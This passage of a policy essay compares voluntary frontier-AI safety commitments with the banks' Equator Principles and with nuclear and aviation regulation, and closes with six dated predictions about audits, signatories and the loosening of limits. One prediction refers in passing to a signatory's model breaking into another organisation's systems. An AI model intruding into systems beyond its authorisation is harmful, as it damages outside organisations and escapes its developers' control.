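AI is more often compared with nuclear power and aviation than with the banks that signed the Equator Principles. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes recent studies that consider the American regulators of those two industries as possible blueprints. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use incident statistics, case histories and experts' assessments to compare AI companies' voluntary schemes with those in nuclear power and aviation. They make recommendations for national regulators and for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They conclude that voluntary schemes can serve an important function because AI companies have the expertise and resources to address new risks, which is a more hopeful view than the banks' record would suggest.

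For a scheme to have this effect, its members must risk losing something valuable if they break with it, as in American nuclear power. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), the utilities' jointly owned insurer requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body. A utility that fell out with its inspectors would therefore risk losing its insurance. Banks risk nothing similar by leaving the Principles.

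The blogger Reddy describes how nuclear operators also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, every operator has to pay an extra premium if the damage from a major accident at any plant exceeds the private insurance. If six AI companies shared a US$12 billion loss equally, an accident at one would cost each of them US$2 billion. Each would then have a strong reason to ask what the others were doing, and to use what it learned. Banks that lend to a dam as a syndicate all lose money if it fails, but AI companies don't share losses in this way.

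Aviation's main lesson is about reporting accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to separate incident reports from liability and have an independent authority investigate, so that people have less to fear from reporting a mistake. American airlines also exchange safety information with their regulator in regular forums, which the FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* names as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and InfoShare. The White House task force instead attached a warning to its order to report AI incidents.

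Both industries became safe with a powerful regulator present, so they are better evidence for combining voluntary schemes with law than for voluntary schemes alone. Simpson and colleagues also chose industries in which such schemes had been key to improving safety, so the Principles and Responsible Care are useful additions because the selection leaves out industries in which the schemes failed. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the American aviation regulator. If Congress created one, aviation would become the better comparison. Without one, American AI companies are closer to the banks' position.

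### Six predictions

The Principles are a single case, and it is easy to find a pattern in one case in hindsight. The AI record up to December 2026 helped to suggest these predictions, so only later events can test them. Even if the predictions come true, that would be modest support for the comparison with banks, since anyone who assumed that companies do whatever costs least would have predicted much the same. The chances in the table are rough judgements, and the conditional ones assume that the condition holds.

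| Prediction | Check by | What would refute it | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten companies will have signed the accord, if it still carries no penalty and no duty to publish audit results | 31 December 2027 | Nine or fewer signatories | 60% |
| At most two of the six current signatories will have published an outside auditor's account of which controls failed | 31 December 2027 | Three or more publish one | 80% |
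| At least one of the six will have loosened a written limit on what it may build or release and cited competitors as a reason, unless a law forbids it | 31 December 2027 | None does | 65% |
| If a company announces that it is leaving any of the three sets of promises, it will say that its own standards are at least as good | 31 December 2029 | A company leaves without saying so | 85% |
| All six will still choose their own auditors, unless a law says otherwise | 31 December 2027 | A public body chooses the auditor for any of them | 90% |
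| If a signatory's model again breaks into another organisation's systems, the company will keep its place in the accord | 31 December 2028 | The White House or the other signatories remove it, or formally find a breach | 90% |

Wide signing is the pattern least certain to carry over. The Principles and the first two sets of AI commitments all gained signatories after their launch, when joining required little. But Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets, did not join the accord, and it still had only six signatories when Stan reported its new deadlines in December. If later versions require more, it would be normal for the number of signatories to grow more slowly.

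The prediction that findings will go unpublished has stronger support. Banks' reports count deals and grades but leave out refusals, breaches and consultants' conclusions. Standard Chartered's figures for 2025 show that all 13 of its Category A project finance deals had an independent review, as did 30 of the 41 in Category B, but not what the reviewers found. The accord does not require any company to publish an audit. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the prediction, which would fail if other companies allowed similar criticism to be published. The redactions in METR's later work on the speed of Anthropic's research fit the prediction better.

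The evidence from banks is mixed on whether companies loosen limits that become costly. Each revision of the Principles made them stricter, but they contained few limits that could stop a loan, and the banks refused to add more. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance did ask banks for costly limits, but it later loosened its rules and then closed.

Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026 already fits this pattern. The person who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise. TheZvi, a critic of the change, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Williams and Freund call version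 3 the policy's most significant update so far in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The recent delays at Anthropic and OpenAI don't contradict the prediction, because no written limit required them. If a company held back a finished model for several months and said its framework required it to, that would be stronger evidence against the prediction.

JPMorgan and Nordea both said when they left the Principles that their own procedures were good enough. No AI company has announced its withdrawal from the 2023 commitments, so there is no comparable case yet. Exits may stay rare because AI companies have little need to leave. They pay no fee and file no annual report, and a company that ignores the Seoul promise to publish a framework stays on the list. The American banks left when a legal change required every member to sign again. AI companies may therefore be more likely to leave when a new text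 asks for their signatures. Amazon and Microsoft may already have dropped out this way, though their absence could have other explanations.

The Equator Principles let banks use their own staff for reviews, and under the model loan clauses the borrower appoints even the project consultant. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise invited their own assessors and set the terms. The accord's first deadline will soon provide a smaller test of how well the banks' record predicts what AI companies will do. Most banks met the minimum reporting terms within two years of accepting them, so all six companies will probably say that they have hired an auditor by 31 December 2026, or soon afterwards. If several do not do even this, the banks' record will have been too optimistic a guide.

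None of the 14 signatories that lent to the Dakota Access pipeline lost its membership, and the scheme responded by changing its rules. AI companies have followed the same course so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in 2026, and all three signed new promises within months. This pattern is less certain to continue than the bank record alone would suggest, because the White House task force could publicly declare that a company had broken the accord, a role no one has ever had for the banks.
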